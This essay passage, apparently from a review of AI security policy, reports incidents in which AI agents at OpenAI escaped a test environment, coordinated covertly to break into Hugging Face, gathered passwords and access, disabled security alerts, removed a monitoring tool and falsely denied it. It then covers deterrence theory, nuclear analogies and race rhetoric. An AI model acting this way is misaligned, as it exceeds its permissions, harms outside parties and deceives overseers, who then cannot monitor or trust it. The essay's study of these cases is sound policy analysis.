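In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to work separately found ways to leave messages for one another, reach the internet and divide the work. No human had told them to do this. They had been trying to solve cybersecurity problems, and most of those they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

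OpenAI's main explanation is that the agents were cheating by looking for answers to copy, and that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave much the same explanation. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, and it had often taken months to discover them.

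Two more cases emerged later that month. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent turned off alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitoring tool while copying a program, then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but The Standard's *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

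These cases show that capable agents can exceed their instructions, cooperate without permission and cause harm outside the company that runs them. They are not evidence that the agents were hostile or had a lasting plan of their own. Most were pursuing a task someone had given them, and some refused to take part in the break-in. But others drifted from their tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. The argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power predicts similar behavior, though here it was on a small scale and lasted only a few days.

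The cases also can't show how often agents misbehave. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning against using the reports to judge frequency, and a company that publishes more cases may be looking harder. The July agents ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. When the company later tested the model with the usual instructions and software around it, attempts to break into its infrastructure were more than 100 times rarer. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself after studying what had gone wrong, and the October agents weakened the monitoring that was supposed to catch the next case.

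The most important lesson for the theory is that an attack can happen without anyone deciding to launch it. A threat of punishment can make governments and companies more careful, but it can't deter an AI agent that is already ignoring its instructions. Denial still works, because a well-protected network is hard for any attacker to enter, including such an agent.

Schelling's model of surprise attack needs little change, because it already includes attacks that nobody rationally chose. In the model, when the advantage of striking first was large, a state would wait only if it put the chance of such an attack below 10 percent. Suppose two governments each put the chance at 5 percent, then let AI agents run cyber operations that could start a war. If each thinks the other's agents add 6 percentage points, both will want to strike first, even though neither has become more aggressive. Tit for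 tat also still applies, but states using it would have to forgive more mistakes, and the US-China incident channel would be useful for explaining them.

### Whether nuclear history is a useful guide

With so many differences, some critics think comparisons with nuclear weapons do more harm than good. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI, then followed up their references. The resulting 43 works fall into four areas:

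- **Early development:** how scientists and governments responded before and just after the first atomic bombs.
- **International security:** races, deterrence and strategy.
- **International institutions and agreements:** above all, whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.
- **Domestic safety rules:** licensing, accident reports and liability, often with lessons from nuclear power.

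Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons object that AI has many uses, private companies build it, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that the comparison can still be useful. It supplies concepts for describing a rivalry, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered the Baruch Plan. It also offers warnings, including one that applies even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb. One study found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, so a country that postpones safety research until it is close to powerful AI can't count on secrecy to give it time for that research.

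Many of the 43 works conclude that a copy of the IAEA wouldn't suit AI, because software changes quickly and is harder to track than uranium. Knowing why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI can help in designing a better one. The works on domestic rules are more optimistic. One is about nuclear liability law, which makes the operator of a plant responsible for accidents and often requires insurance. A similar rule for AI would reduce the gap in the example above between a company's losses and its country's.

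Hatz's review shows how people use the nuclear analogy better than it shows whether the analogy leads them to good policies. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations or didn't engage enough with a nuclear case, which would exclude many writers who thought the comparison was not worth making. The review also doesn't show whether the same writers would have reached better conclusions by studying electricity or the internet.

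Nuclear history seems most reliable as a source of warnings, because a single failure is enough to show that a plan can go wrong. Borrowed concepts need more care because they come with assumptions. Deterrence theory, for example, assumes that the other side is an aggressor.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Constructivist scholars of international relations argue that what states want depends partly on how they see one another. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist, observed that Americans fear five North Korean nuclear weapons more than 500 British ones. By the same reasoning, calling AI development an arms race could help to make it one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of Cambridge essays whose writers worry less about whether the label is accurate than about whether it will become self-fulfilling.

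The stag hunt shows one way this could happen. In the earlier example, if American speeches lowered China's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 70 to 60 percent, China would start racing even though it still wanted mutual restraint. Better information could end that race. Constructivists also make the stronger claim that years of such talk can change what a government wants, until it values beating its rival for its own sake. Better information could not end a race with that cause.

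Race talk can also weaken people in the other country who favour caution. In the first line of its 2025 AI plan, the White House says the United States is racing for global dominance. Transformer reports that a participant at a Shanghai meeting that summer said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

One remark at a meeting is weak evidence, and the wider record is mixed. Americans began warning of an AI race with China in 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues still don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence. If they are right, nine years of warnings have not started that race. Where China has responded, it is hard to tell whether it was reacting to what Americans said or to what they did. The American chip controls of 2022 would have given China a reason to build its own chips even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race.

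The effect on the United States is easier to see, because politicians and companies openly use the race to argue against regulation. This alone could eventually start a two-sided race if Chinese leaders respond to what American companies build rather than to what American officials say. Changing how officials talk about the race would then achieve little unless American companies also slowed their AI development.
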